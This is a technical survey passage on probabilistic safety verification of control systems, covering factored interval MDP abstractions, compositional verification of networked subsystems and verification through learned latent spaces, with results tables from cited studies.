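Multiplying the bounds for the separate variables is a common shortcut, but it discards information, as a small example from Mathiesen and colleagues shows. The example has two variables with two cells each. The first variable lands in its first cell with probability at most 0.5, and the second lands in its first cell with probability at most 0.8. Multiplying these gives an upper bound of 0.4 on the probability that both land in their first cells.

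The flat model's intervals then allow a distribution that gives the four joint boxes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.22. Independent variables cannot produce this distribution. They can reach 0.4 in the first box only if the two chances are 0.5 and 0.8, and then the opposite box must have probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, not 0.22. The adversary can therefore use this distribution in a flat model but not in a factored one.

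In one step of value iteration on this example, the flat model gives a lower bound of 2.06 and the factored model gives 2.16. The higher bound is closer to the true value. The results can exceed 1 because the example gives the boxes arbitrary values.

### Minimising one variable at a time

The tighter set makes the inner minimum harder to compute. In a flat model, the adversary chooses one distribution over all the joint cells, and a sorting routine finds the worst one. In a factored model, it chooses a separate distribution for each variable, and the quantity to minimise,

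Σₜ V(t) × γ₁(t₁) × … × γₙ(tₙ)

multiplies those choices together. The sorting routine cannot handle products of unknowns, and nobody yet has an efficient exact method for this problem.

Mathiesen and colleagues instead compute a slightly pessimistic answer, one variable at a time. For each combination of cells in which the first n − 1 variables could land, they use the sorting routine to find the worst distribution for the last variable alone. This gives a table of values with one fewer axis. They then do the same for variable n − 1, and so on until a single number is left.

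For example, suppose two variables each land in a left or a right cell, and each has a chance of landing left between 0.4 and 0.6. The value is 1 if they land on the same side and 0 otherwise. The worst case for the second variable is a 0.4 chance of landing left if the first lands left, and a 0.4 chance of landing right if the first lands right. The expected value is 0.4 in both cases, so the final answer is 0.4 whatever the distribution of the first variable.

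The exact minimum is higher, at 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and occurs when one variable lands left with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. The step-by-step method gives a lower answer because it lets the adversary choose the second variable's distribution after seeing where the first landed. With independent noise, the second distribution cannot depend on the first outcome, so the method's answer is too low but still sound. A flat model with multiplied bounds gives an even lower answer because it allows each joint box any probability from 0.16 to 0.36, and the sorting routine returns 0.32.

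Mathiesen and colleagues prove that their method is never looser than a flat model with multiplied bounds. Their proof does not cover flat models that use the exact extremes of the kernel, and IMPaCT, which searches for those extremes numerically, did very slightly better than their method in one of their tests.

### What the experiments reached

The table shows average lower bounds over ten time steps from experiments by Mathiesen and colleagues. The flat figure is the better result from the two flat methods they tried.

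| System | Variables | Cells | Factored lower bound | Average gap | Flat lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reaching a goal | 2 | 400 | 0.889 | 0.11 | 0.890 |
| Car parking | 2 | 1,600 | 0.269 | 0.39 | 0.213 |
| Building heating | 4 | 1,225 | 0.263 | 0.73 | 0.174 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 192,000 | 0.004 | 0.76 | 0.000 |
| Linear system | 6 | 262,144 | 0.958 | 0.04 | No result |
| Linear system | 7 | 2,097,152 | 0.952 | 0.05 | No result |

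The seven-variable result is the most impressive. The method used 2.3 GB of memory, while a flat table would need about 30,000 times as much. Building the model took 66 seconds, and computing the bounds took about 13,900 seconds (just under four hours).

The system itself was easy to keep safe, however. It had no control inputs, and its equations were

xᵢ' = 0.7xᵢ − 0.1xᵢ₊₁ + noise

with the last variable linked back to the first. The safe set was the box in which every variable lies between -1 and 1. Apart from the noise, each step shrinks the largest coordinate by at least a fifth, so the system keeps moving away from danger. The variables do interact, which makes this a fairer test than IMPaCT's 14-variable benchmark. But eight cells per axis were enough only because the dynamics forgive a coarse grid.

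The factored method gave weaker bounds on the cart-pole, whose dynamics come from a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. It built the abstraction in about four minutes instead of almost twelve hours, but its average lower bound was only 0.004. The average gap between the bounds was 0.76, which is too wide to tell whether the system is unsafe or the method is too pessimistic.

The coarse grid is part of the explanation. Each velocity variable runs from about -34 to 34 and is divided into 20 cells, so each cell is about 3.4 units wide, more than ten times the typical size of the noise. The model therefore represents speed only very roughly, and storing the bounds more efficiently does not make it more precise.

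Saving memory can still improve accuracy indirectly, by allowing a finer grid. The factored method used 3.1 MB for the heating model. Doubling the number of cells along each of the four axes would multiply that memory by 32 rather than 256, to about 100 MB, roughly what IMPaCT used for the coarse grid. In further tests on the heating and parking models, Mathiesen's team found that the average gap shrank as the grid became finer.

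The factored model's advantage is less clear against SySCoRe run without its model-reduction step. On the parking problem over 100 steps, the factored model had an average gap of 0.020 with 50 cells per axis and used 36 MB. SySCoRe needed 300 cells per axis to reach a gap of 0.029, but it used only 29 MB. With two variables, the methods are therefore about equally memory-efficient. The difference in cells per axis would matter far more with six variables, where 50 per axis makes 16 billion joint cells and 300 per axis makes 730 trillion.

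### Learning the bounds from data

These experiments require the system's equations or a network trained to stand in for them. Nazeri and colleagues instead build factored models directly from recorded transitions. For each cell and action, they collect the transitions that started in that cell. Each transition shows where a single point landed under the noise, but the bounds have to hold for every point in the cell.

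A known limit on how sharply the dynamics can vary fills this gap. Under the same noise, any other point in the cell must land within a certain distance of the recorded landing point, so each sample becomes an interval on each axis. As with reachable sets, counting the intervals that fit inside a destination and those that touch it gives the bounds. A standard statistical correction loosens both bounds to allow for the limited number of samples. In the experiments, all the bounds held at once with at least 95% confidence.

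Their largest test was a robot moving in a plane, with two position variables, two velocity variables and nine actions. At 30 cells per axis, the grid has 810,000 cells. The factored model took up 3.4 GB, while the flat one needed 80 GB and did not fit on their 18 GB laptop. The guaranteed probability of reaching the goal rose from 50% with 1,000 samples for each action in each cell to 79% with 5,000 and 87% with 25,000.

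The memory saving is about 24-fold, much smaller than the 6,750-fold saving the formulas predict, because both programs leave out zero entries and a flat table has far more of them. Factored models therefore save less memory compared with a well-written flat tool than compared with a full table.

The amount of data is a bigger problem. At 25,000 samples for each of 810,000 × 9 pairs, the best result used about 180 billion transitions. A simulator can produce that many, but a single real robot taking one step per second, as in the model, would need about 5,800 years. A fifth variable with 30 cells would multiply that time by 30.

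Factoring reduces this burden only slightly. Because there are fewer bounds to estimate, each can take a larger share of the 5% allowance for error, but the number of samples depends only logarithmically on that share. By the formula Nazeri's team derive, the planar robot's factored model needs about 27% fewer samples per pair than a flat model for intervals of the same width.

Learning from samples also cannot guarantee any chance of staying safe forever, however much data there is, unless someone supplies a limit on how large the noise can be. A finite number of samples can never show that a transition is impossible, so every upper bound on a transition's probability stays above zero. Over an unlimited time, the adversary can use these tiny probabilities repeatedly until the system fails. Guarantees over a fixed number of steps do not have this problem.

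### What stays exponential

A factored model still has κⁿ joint source cells. For each one, the program has to store a value, a choice of action and a set of bounds. With 20 variables and eight cells per axis, the values alone would take up about nine million terabytes.

Computing time improves even less than memory. In the seven-variable test, the step-by-step minimisation solves about 300,000 small sorting problems for every source cell, and there are two million source cells. In general, the time for one step of value iteration is proportional to

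κ^(2n) × |A| × log κ

whereas a flat model has log(κⁿ) in place of log κ. That saves only a factor of n, which is seven in this case.

In the experiments, going from six variables to seven multiplied the memory used by about 10 and the time to compute the bounds by 39, from six minutes to almost four hours. At that rate, eight variables would take six days on the same machine, nine eight months, and ten 25 years. The machine had more than enough memory for eight variables, so time is now the tighter limit.

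Factored models therefore solve part of the problem the pessimist raises. Independent noise is a form of structure, and exploiting it roughly doubles the number of variables that fit in memory. But the running time still grows as κ^(2n), so the method will not reach the hundreds of variables that a general-purpose world model might need. Reaching that scale would also require structure in how the variables influence each other.

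### Sparse dependencies

So far, the bounds for each variable depend on the whole joint state, but often they don't need to. In the seven-variable linear system, the next value of each variable depends only on its own current value and that of one neighbour. A dynamic Bayesian network represents this kind of structure as a graph, with an arrow from each current variable to each next-step variable that it directly influences. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it.

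If every variable has at most k parents, the model needs a set of bounds only for each combination of the parents' cells. The total falls to about

2nκ^(k+1)|A|

numbers, which grows exponentially with the number of parents but only linearly with the number of variables. For the seven-variable system, where k = 2, this comes to 57 kB instead of 1.9 GB. A system of 100 variables with three parents each would need 6.6 MB.

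Soudjani, Abate and Majumdar applied this idea to continuous systems in papers from 2015 and 2017. According to Nazeri and colleagues, that method starts from a known model, computes a transition distribution for each coordinate, and bounds the resulting error in the probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps. Nazeri's team leave sparsity out of their own method for now, although it could greatly reduce the data they need. In their planar robot, motion along one axis does not affect motion along the other. Each variable depends on at most two state variables and one of three accelerations, which gives 2,700 combinations instead of 7.3 million. At 25,000 samples per combination, the robot would need about two years of data instead of 5,800.

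Verification can take a lot of computation even when the model is small, because value iteration also needs the value function. Koller and Parr pointed out in 1999 that a compact description of the transitions does not guarantee a compact value function. Suppose, for example, that only the first variable in the linear system has to stay safe. The chance that it stays safe for one step depends on variables 1 and 2. The chance that it stays safe for two steps depends on where both of those will be after the first step, and therefore on variables 1, 2 and 3. The chance that it stays safe for six steps depends on all seven variables. The table of values then has κ⁷ entries, even though the model fits in a few kilobytes.

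Still, the dependence in this example is weak. Moving the seventh variable by one unit shifts the first, six steps later, by 0.1⁶, or a millionth of a unit. A method that ignored distant variables would lose almost nothing, provided it could bound the error soundly. Verifying components separately is one way to attempt this. But where small disturbances grow over time, distant variables may matter as much as near ones, and ignoring them would then fail.

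### Variables that never interact

The value function stays compact when the variables do not influence each other at all. *Unraveling tensor structures in correct-by-design controller synthesis* (Wang, Sun and Haesaert, 2025) uses this to avoid storing the joint table. It considers systems that split into separate agents, which share a task but each have their own dynamics, noise and control input.

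A table of values with one axis for each variable is a tensor. Some tensors are sums of a few simple terms, each of which multiplies together one function per variable:

V(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σᵣ aᵣ(x₁) × bᵣ(x₂) × …

A sum of R such terms needs R × n × κ numbers, so its size grows linearly with the number of variables if R stays small. With two variables and 1,000 cells each, a single term takes 2,000 numbers, and the full table takes a million.

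At the start of value iteration, one term is enough. Because the agents are independent, each step can then apply the dynamics to every term one variable at a time. The number of terms grows with the complexity of the task. Suppose two robots must stay safe until either reaches its goal. At each step, they can succeed in two non-overlapping ways: the first robot arrives, or the second arrives and the first does not. Each step therefore adds two terms.

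More complex tasks can produce terms much faster, so Wang and colleagues drop those that contribute little. Because no term is negative, the sum of the remaining terms is still a valid lower bound. Wang and colleagues also require each agent to choose its actions using only its own state and the current stage of the task. The resulting policy may be suboptimal, but its bound is sound for the finite model.

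On a laptop, the method handled a four-variable problem with 10¹² joint cells in 131 seconds, using 800 MB. The largest test had nine variables and 10²⁷ joint cells, but it only required every variable to stay within limits for five steps, so multiplying the one-variable answers would solve it, as with IMPaCT's 14-variable benchmark. The team also ran a harder test, with up to 10¹⁸ cells, in which the agents had to stay safe until one of them reached a target.

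These calculations apply to a finite model and do not by themselves cover a continuous system. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) connect the two in *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems*. For each agent, they bound the chance δ that the continuous system and its grid model drift too far apart in one step, and they subtract this loss as the calculation proceeds.

The calculation scales to 20 agents with 100 cells each, where the joint grid has 10⁴⁰ cells, but the guarantee becomes useless almost immediately. Because δ is 0.0717 for every agent, the guaranteed probability after one step is at most (1 − 0.0717)²⁰, or about 23%, even if nothing else goes wrong. After seven steps, it is below one in ten thousand.

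A finer grid reduces the loss, and with this method it takes little memory. In another test, four robots moving in a plane had to complete a package-delivery task. With 1,200 cells for each of the eight variables, δ fell to 0.0004. The method needed at most 476 terms at a time, or about 37 MB, for a problem with 4 × 10²⁴ joint cells. For three sets of starting positions, the guaranteed probability of success within 20 steps was 0.616, 0.615 and 0.162. Among grid-based methods, this one comes closest to a useful guarantee in a high dimension.

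The task did not require the robots to interact, and Wang and colleagues leave tasks that require interaction between robots for future work. Even a rule as basic as "do not collide" is hard to represent compactly. If two robots on a line must stay a metre apart, the forbidden region is a diagonal strip, and describing the allowed region takes about one term for every cell along the axis. Each step then multiplies the number of terms by roughly κ, unless the program merges or drops some. If the robots can also push each other, the dynamics no longer separate by agent, so the method does not apply.

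### How hard the general case is

Computer scientists have studied how hard it is to plan in factored models of this kind, usually with variables that take only a few values. In 1997, Michael Littman proved that deciding whether such a model has a policy with at least a given chance of success is complete for exponential time, so every algorithm for the problem provably takes exponential time on some inputs. If the policy may take only a moderate number of steps, the problem is complete for polynomial space, and most researchers believe that such problems also need exponential time. Mundhenk and colleagues later worked out how the difficulty depends on the time horizon, what the controller can observe and how compactly the model is written.

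A sparse factored model can be hard to verify because it can act as a computer. Consider a long row of variables, each with a handful of possible values, where each variable's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Every variable has just three parents, and the model's description is tiny. With suitable rules, the row can still carry out any computation that fits in its memory. Determining whether it ever reaches an unsafe state is then as hard as determining what an arbitrary program will eventually do within the same memory, even without any noise.

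Like Chow and Tsitsiklis's lower bound, these theorems concern the worst case, so they do not show that any particular world model is hard to verify. A building where the temperatures of neighbouring rooms gradually even out is far from the worst case, because the effect of a small change soon fades. An AI agent that writes and runs software is much closer to it, because part of the agent's environment is a computer, where changing a single bit can change everything that happens afterwards.

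## The case for verifying components separately

A factored model stores its transitions compactly but still needs a value for every joint state. Researchers avoid building the joint grid by dividing the system into subsystems, such as the rooms of a building, and verifying each on its own small grid. They treat the effects of neighbouring subsystems as a disturbance of limited size, then use a theorem to combine the separate guarantees into one for the whole system.

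With 20 variables and eight cells per axis, a single grid has about 10¹⁸ cells, and a flat table of bounds for one action takes up 2 × 10³⁷ bytes. Ten grids over two variables each, one per subsystem, have 640 cells in total, and their tables take up 655 kB. Adding an eleventh subsystem increases the total table size by a tenth, whereas adding two variables to the single grid multiplies its table size by 4,096.

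The 655 kB figure does not include the effects of neighbouring subsystems on each other. If each subsystem's table also has to record how its transitions depend on two of a neighbour's variables, the table grows 64-fold and the total rises to 42 MB. The memory needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of variables in the largest subsystem plus the number of outside variables that affect it. Taking the worst case over all possible behaviour of the neighbours keeps the tables small but loosens the bounds.

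### Assuming that the neighbours behave

Assume-guarantee reasoning is the simplest way to combine guarantees. We prove that each component stays safe assuming its neighbours do, then show that the assumptions support each other.

Take the ring of seven variables from the previous section,

xᵢ' = 0.7xᵢ − 0.1xᵢ₊₁ + noise

where each variable has to stay between -1 and 1, and suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. As long as the neighbour is within its limits, it can shift xᵢ by at most 0.1 per step in either direction. We can therefore study xᵢ alone and let an adversary choose the shift at every step. If the variable starts at zero, its chance of leaving the safe range within ten steps is at most about 5 in a million. A fine grid over one variable can get close to that figure at almost no cost.

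The argument isn't circular, even though each variable's safety depends on the next one's all the way round the ring. Until the first moment any variable leaves its range, all the neighbours are within their limits, so the bound for a single variable covers that first failure. The chance that any of the seven fails is therefore at most the sum of their separate bounds, or about 33 in a million.

This reasoning also works when the same gust of wind hits several components at once, a case that a factored model cannot represent. The sum of the separate bounds is valid however the failures are related, provided each step's noise is independent of the past.

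Assumptions can be probabilistic too. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues showed in 2013 how to verify finite probabilistic models using assumptions such as "the sensor responds at least 98% of the time".

### How the guarantee weakens

Adding up failure probabilities in this way is called the union bound. If 1,000 components each fail with probability at most 10⁻⁶, the probability that at least one fails is at most 10⁻³. If the failures are independent, the true probability could be 0.0009995, so the bound is nearly exact. If they all have a single common cause, the true probability could be as low as 10⁻⁶, making the bound a thousand times too high.

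To guarantee a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁶ for the whole system, each of the 1,000 components would need a bound of 10⁻⁹. That requires finer grids and a very accurate model of rare events. With a million components at 10⁻⁶ each, the union bound is 1, which is no guarantee.

### Stochastic simulation functions

For more complex tasks, engineers often want a finite model of each component that they can use to design a controller. They then need to know how far the real network can drift from the network of finite models. Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Compositional (In)Finite Abstractions for Large-Scale Interconnected Stochastic Systems*, measure this with a stochastic simulation function. It assigns a number V to each pair of a real state x and a model state x̂, and it has to meet two conditions. Leaving out a term for the control input that is zero in their examples, these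 are

α(‖y − ŷ‖) ≤ V(x, x̂)

E[V at the next step] ≤ max{κ(V), ρ(‖w − ŵ‖), ψ}

Here y and ŷ are the outputs of the real component and its model, and w and ŵ are the influences each receives from its neighbours. Under the first condition, a small V means the outputs are close. The second limits the average value of V after one step. The function κ describes how an existing gap shrinks, ρ describes how much the neighbours' gaps contribute, and ψ is the error from rounding the state to the centre of a cell.

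One case study is a circular building where each room has a heater and exchanges heat with the two rooms beside it. V is the squared difference between a room's real temperature and its temperature in the model. The existing V shrinks to at most 0.99V, a neighbour's squared difference adds at most 0.91 times its value, and ψ is 7.6 times the square of the rounding error.

Lavaei's team combine the components using a small-gain condition. It requires that an error passed around any closed loop of components, with the relevant function applied at each link, end up smaller than it started. The components then cannot keep amplifying each other's errors. A single link can still enlarge the error. For example, in a loop of two links, one can multiply errors by 1.6 if the other multiplies them by 0.5, since the product is 0.8. In the circular building, every factor is below 1, so the condition holds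 for any number of rooms.

The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) compares two common versions of the test. The version just described takes the largest component error as the error of the network. An older version adds the errors, which gives a looser result for big networks, but it is easier to check because it only requires the spectral radius of one matrix to be below 1.

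### Dissipativity

Small-gain conditions consider how strongly components affect each other but ignore the direction of the effect. Suppose that two components follow

x₁' = 0.7x₁ + 0.4x₂

x₂' = 0.7x₂ − 0.4x₁

apart from noise. A constant push of size 1 from the neighbour would eventually move either component by 0.4/(1 − 0.7), or 1.33. The product around the loop is 1.78, so a small-gain test fails. Yet the pair is stable. The first component pushes the second down whenever the second pushes the first up, and x₁² + x₂² falls by 35% at every step.

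Dissipativity conditions can take advantage of this. They treat V as something like stored energy and keep an account of what each component receives from its neighbours and passes on. When the two accounts above are added, the x₁x₂ terms cancel exactly. For a general network, the test combines all the accounts with a matrix describing the connections and checks that the network as a whole cannot generate energy. Standard optimisation software can run this test.

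Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani (2017), in *From Dissipativity Theory to Compositional Construction of Finite Markov Decision Processes*, applied the method to circular buildings of 15 and 200 rooms. The rooms' rounding errors add up, so keeping the same accuracy with four times as many rooms requires cells half as wide. This is feasible with one variable per room. The 200-room test was also easier in one respect, because its rooms lost heat to the outside much faster, which made errors fade sooner.

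Both kinds of test normally require each component to be stable, or at least possible to stabilise by itself. *Compositional Abstraction of Large-Scale Stochastic Systems* (2019) relaxes this requirement by checking that the gap shrinks over several steps instead of at every step. The relaxed test can accept a component that is stable only because of its neighbours.

### What the network studies reached

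The largest case studies have far more variables than any grid over joint states:

| Study | Network | Variables | Steps | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavaei and colleagues, 2017 | 200 rooms, each linked to two others | 200 | 10 | Combined gap at most 0.63 °C, with probability at least 90% |
| Lavaei and colleagues, 2018 | 1,000 rooms, each linked to two others | 1,000 | 100 | Largest gap at most 0.5 °C, with probability at least 98% |
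| Lavaei and colleagues, 2018 | 20 nonlinear subsystems, all linked | 100 | 100 | Largest gap at most 0.5, with probability at least 92% |

The same three researchers later applied this approach to a ring road of 200 cells, with a controller meant to keep fewer than 20 vehicles in each.

The 20-subsystem network is the hardest of the three in the table because each subsystem has five variables. That was too many for a practical grid, so Lavaei's team first reduced each subsystem to a single variable. The reduction was easier than usual because all five variables in a subsystem received the same random disturbance and each had its own control input. The subsystems were also weakly coupled, so a one-unit change in any variable outside a subsystem moved the variables inside it by only 0.001.

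The guarantees in the table cover how closely a finite model tracks the real system, not whether the system is safe. In the 1,000-room building, every room has to stay between 19 and 21 °C. If the model may be wrong by half a degree, we have to prove that its temperatures stay between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. Even with a perfect controller that aimed every room at exactly 20 °C, noise with a standard deviation of 0.21 °C per step would push about 17 rooms outside that narrower band at each step. The 98% guarantee therefore can't give a useful bound on the probability that every room stays between 19 and 21 °C.

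A more direct calculation gives a much smaller margin. The real building and the model receive the same noise, so it cancels out of the gap between their temperatures. With the heat-flow figures in the case study, a room's gap at the next step is at most 0.4 times its current gap, plus 0.1 times the gap of each neighbour, plus a rounding error of 0.0025 °C. The largest gap in the building therefore cannot exceed 0.0025/(1 − 0.6), or about 0.006 °C, while the temperatures remain on the grid. With that margin, a controller with perfect aim would have a provable failure probability of about 22% for all 1,000 rooms over 100 steps, mostly because of the noise itself. Verifying the rooms separately therefore does not require the half-degree margin, which comes from the general theorem.

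### Larger networks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved towards certificates, which avoid grids even within a component. *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (Akbarzadeh, Samari and colleagues, 2025) handles networks of up to 2,000 subsystems with two or three variables each. The equations are partly unknown, but the connections between subsystems are known. For each subsystem, the method uses a single run of 11 to 20 noisy samples to construct a controller and a function Bᵢ. This function is low where the subsystem starts, high where it is unsafe, and tends to fall over time unless neighbouring subsystems push it up. Each calculation took four to eleven seconds on a laptop. The dynamics have no random noise, so the certificate guarantees that the network never enters the unsafe set, rather than bounding the probability that it does.

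However, their theorem defines the network as unsafe only when every subsystem is in its own unsafe region at the same time. The proof adds up all the functions and shows that the total never exceeds its starting limit. In a ring of 2,000 chaotic oscillators, each function starts at no more than 501.44 and is at least 514.51 wherever its oscillator is unsafe. The limit on the total is therefore 2,000 × 501.44, which by itself does not rule out 1,949 oscillators being unsafe at once.

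In a network of identical subsystems like this one, a short extra argument shows that every subsystem stays safe if the coupling is weak enough to pass the test that Akbarzadeh's team use. The neighbours of the subsystem with the highest Bᵢ then cannot push that value above the starting limit, so no other subsystem can exceed the limit either. In a network of different subsystems, a limit on the total may not give a useful limit on each one.

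Other recent papers relax different assumptions. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) covers networks of unlimited size, even when the connections between subsystems are unknown. The amount of data required depends on the size of a subsystem, not the network. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) combines local functions for systems in which raising one variable never lowers another later.

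Verifying components separately does not remove the curse of dimensionality inside each component. As *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* points out, methods that assume a limit on how sharply the dynamics vary still need exponentially more samples as the number of variables in each subsystem grows. The survey also lists networks whose connections are both unknown and changing as an open problem. A world model for a household robot would be such a network, since a cup has no effect on the robot's arm until the arm picks it up.

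### When the coupling is strong

In the seven-variable ring, the local proof fails when components affect each other too strongly. With a coupling of 0.1, the worst-case neighbour can hold a variable at an average of 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, which is well inside the safe range. With a coupling of 0.4, it could push the average to 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33, which is outside the range. The proof can't rule this out because its only assumption about the neighbour is that it stays between -1 and 1.

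Adding connections has a similar effect, even when each one is weak. Akbarzadeh's team tested a network of 1,000 oscillators in which every oscillator affected every other, with a coupling of 0.00002 instead of the 0.01 used in the ring. They say they used fewer subsystems in fully connected networks because the condition for combining subsystems becomes harder to satisfy.

A safe system can fail the test, as the pair of components with opposite effects shows. One remedy is to merge strongly coupled components and verify them together. But merging two subsystems of two variables each replaces two 64-cell grids with one of 4,096 cells, and merging ten brings back the grid of 10¹⁸ cells. The method therefore works best on systems made of small clusters with weak links between them. Buildings often have this structure, but software environments may not.

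### Safety properties that do not split

Even when components are not coupled, a safety requirement may involve several of them, as a ban on collisions does. Suppose two drones share a ten-metre corridor and must stay at least a metre apart. We could give one drone the first 4.5 metres and the other the last 4.5. We can then prove separately that each drone stays in its zone, and together the proofs rule out a collision. But the drones can never pass each other or even visit the other end, so this method may fail to prove that a safe mission is safe.

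Limits on totals are similar. If 1,000 houses share a power line that can carry 2 MW, the requirement can be split by allowing each house 2 kW. A house that runs an oven and a kettle together would then exceed its limit even if the line were nearly idle.

For an AI agent, the equivalent problem is a harmful combination of harmless steps. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send email, but not to email the file's contents. Separate proofs about each tool would not rule this out unless the interface between the tools recorded where the information came from. Each such record adds variables to the interface, which makes each part harder to verify.

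### Composing learned policies

Components can also follow one another in time. If a robot has to cross several rooms, it is in only one at a time, so the verifier can handle each room separately and add up the cell counts. Nine rooms with 64 cells each need 576 cells.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues apply this idea to neural-network controllers in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023). They represent a task as a graph in which each edge is a smaller reach-avoid problem, such as getting from one room to the next without hitting a wall. For each edge, they train a policy together with a certificate that proves a lower bound on its success probability from every permitted starting point. If the goal region of each edge lies within the starting region of the next, the bounds multiply along the path. Five edges at 95% each give only 77% for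 the whole task, which is why the team also derived a tighter bound for a single edge. Their prototype found policies with proven success probabilities in a plane divided into nine rooms, with random disturbances, but the physical state was only a position in two dimensions.

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues use richer environments in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2025). Their agent has a map of the rooms but doesn't know in advance how things behave inside them. It learns a policy and a compressed model for each room, and a planner uses the map to choose which policy to apply where. Statistical bounds on the quality of the compressed models carry over to the complete plan. The case studies include moving obstacles and visual inputs, so they are closer to a learned world model than heating networks are.

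The policies are also reusable, which matters for agents that face many tasks. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes building general world models from parts that have already passed verification. In one example, a warehouse robot finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the route is safe, but the training data contained no forklifts there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has collected enough data. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

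Composition over time still depends on what passes from one component to the next. A policy that is safe when the robot enters a room slowly may fail if the previous policy sends it in at full speed, so the interface must include speed as well as position. If the battery runs down or a forklift follows the robot through the door, the interface must also include the battery level or the forklift. The approach saves the most work when a few variables can describe everything from one room that affects the next.

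## The case for compressing the model first

Dividing a system into components doesn't reduce the number of variables in each component. Other researchers want to reduce that number before building a grid. They think safety often depends on a few hidden quantities, however many numbers a model uses to record them. If an encoder can find those quantities, the grid only has to cover the latent space. With two latent variables and 50 cells per axis, a grid has 2,500 cells and a flat table of bounds for one action takes up 100 MB, whether the original system had seven variables or 7,000.

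Compressing the model first can work. SySCoRe got a useful result for a seven-variable model of a building after reducing it to two variables. But SySCoRe started from known equations, whereas a learned world model consists of networks that nobody designed with proofs in mind. The difficulty is proving something about the compressed model that also holds for the real system.

### What a transferred guarantee needs

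Write E for the encoder, f for the real dynamics and z = E(x) for the latent point of a real state x. Suppose a verifier lays a grid over the latent space and proves that no path through it enters an unsafe cell. The proof applies to the real system if two conditions hold:

- every cell that contains the latent point of an unsafe state counts as unsafe;
- for every real state x that the encoder maps into a cell, the model allows a move from that cell to the one containing E(f(x)).

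The second condition ensures that the model allows each encoded step of a real run, so the encoded run is one of the paths the verifier checked. Since none of those paths enters an unsafe cell, the first condition ensures that the real run never reaches an unsafe state. By contrast, a cell counts as part of the goal only if every state that maps into it is in the real goal.

With noise, the second condition becomes the soundness condition for an IMDP. The ambiguity set has to cover every state that maps into the cell, and those states may differ greatly in the information the encoder discarded.

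Ordinary training ensures neither condition. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct its input with a low average error. A small obstacle in a camera image fills only a few pixels, so omitting it barely increases that error.

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, examined how accurate the latent dynamics have to be. They compared encoding the next real state with predicting the next latent state from the current one. If the two results always nearly agree, a certificate for the latent system carries over to the original one, with a safety margin proportional to the largest disagreement. They applied this to balancing a pole on a cart and keeping two vehicles from colliding.

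### When one latent point stands for many states

An encoder that reduces the number of variables usually maps many real states to the same latent point, and those states may then move to different places. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, illustrate this with the system

x' = x + y

y' = 0.1x − y

and an encoder that keeps only the sum, z = x + y. Adding the two equations gives z' = 1.1x. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have z = 1, but the first moves to z' = 1.1 and the second to z' = 0. If x and y lie between -1 and 1, a state with z = 1 can have any x from 0 to 1. The most precise correct statement about its successor is that z' lies somewhere in [0, 1.1]. The latent dynamics are therefore set-valued, which means that they give a set of possible successors instead of a single one.

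This system is deterministic, and all of the uncertainty comes from the encoder. A network trained to predict a single successor might output 0.55, the middle of the range. Its average error could be acceptable, but a proof that relied on that prediction would be unsound.

The uncertainty also builds up over time because, after each step, the latent model allows every x that fits the new z, including values that the previous step ruled out. In this system the next x equals the current z, so z is 1.1 times its value two steps earlier. A model that also stores the previous latent value can predict the next one perfectly, but it then has two variables, as many as the original system.

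Reed and colleagues point out that set-valued dynamics appear whenever the latent space has too few variables to reproduce the system's behaviour. Verification may still succeed if the sets stay small. If they spread over much of the latent space, almost every cell can reach an unsafe one and the proof fails.

### A grid over a learned latent space

Reed and colleagues built a verification method around set-valued dynamics. The method takes recorded transitions of a system whose equations may be unknown and returns a set of starting states from which the system will reach a goal without hitting an obstacle.

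Reed and colleagues first train an encoder whose outputs are convex functions of its inputs, with some further restrictions on its layers. An unrestricted network can map two distant regions of the state space to the same latent point while mapping the states between them elsewhere. The successors of that point might then form two separate clusters, and a single interval around both would include many states that are not possible successors. They prove that with their encoder, the real states that map to each latent point form one connected set. If the real dynamics are continuous, the possible successors of each latent point also form a connected set.

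The method then maps the goal and the obstacles into the latent space. For each obstacle, it encodes a large random sample of points, draws the smallest convex shape around the encoded points, enlarges that shape by a small margin and treats everything inside as unsafe. For the goal, it removes any part of the latent region that a state outside the goal could map to.

The method then learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a regression technique that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. An ordinary Gaussian process predicts a single successor for each z. Reed and colleagues add a hidden coordinate c to represent what the encoder discarded, and learn z' as a function of z and c. In the two-variable example, c could be x. Varying c over all its values gives the set of successors, which the method widens by a bound on the regression error.

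Finally, it divides the latent space into cells and includes a transition wherever the widened set touches another cell. A standard search finds the cells from which every path reaches the goal safely. By the correctness theorem, every real state that maps into one of these cells meets the requirement, with confidence at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that the dynamics are smooth enough for the regression bound to apply and that the data are good enough to learn them accurately.

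The experiments used a confidence of at least 99.99%, with these average results over five trials:

| System | Original variables | Latent variables | Latent volume verified | Time to build the abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying rotation | 3 | 2 | 100% | 495 s |
| The same with redundant variables | 6 | 2 | 100% | 1,817 s |
| The same with an obstacle | 6 | 2 | 47% | 4,227 s |
| Robot with range sensors | 26 | 2 | 48% | 6,239 s |

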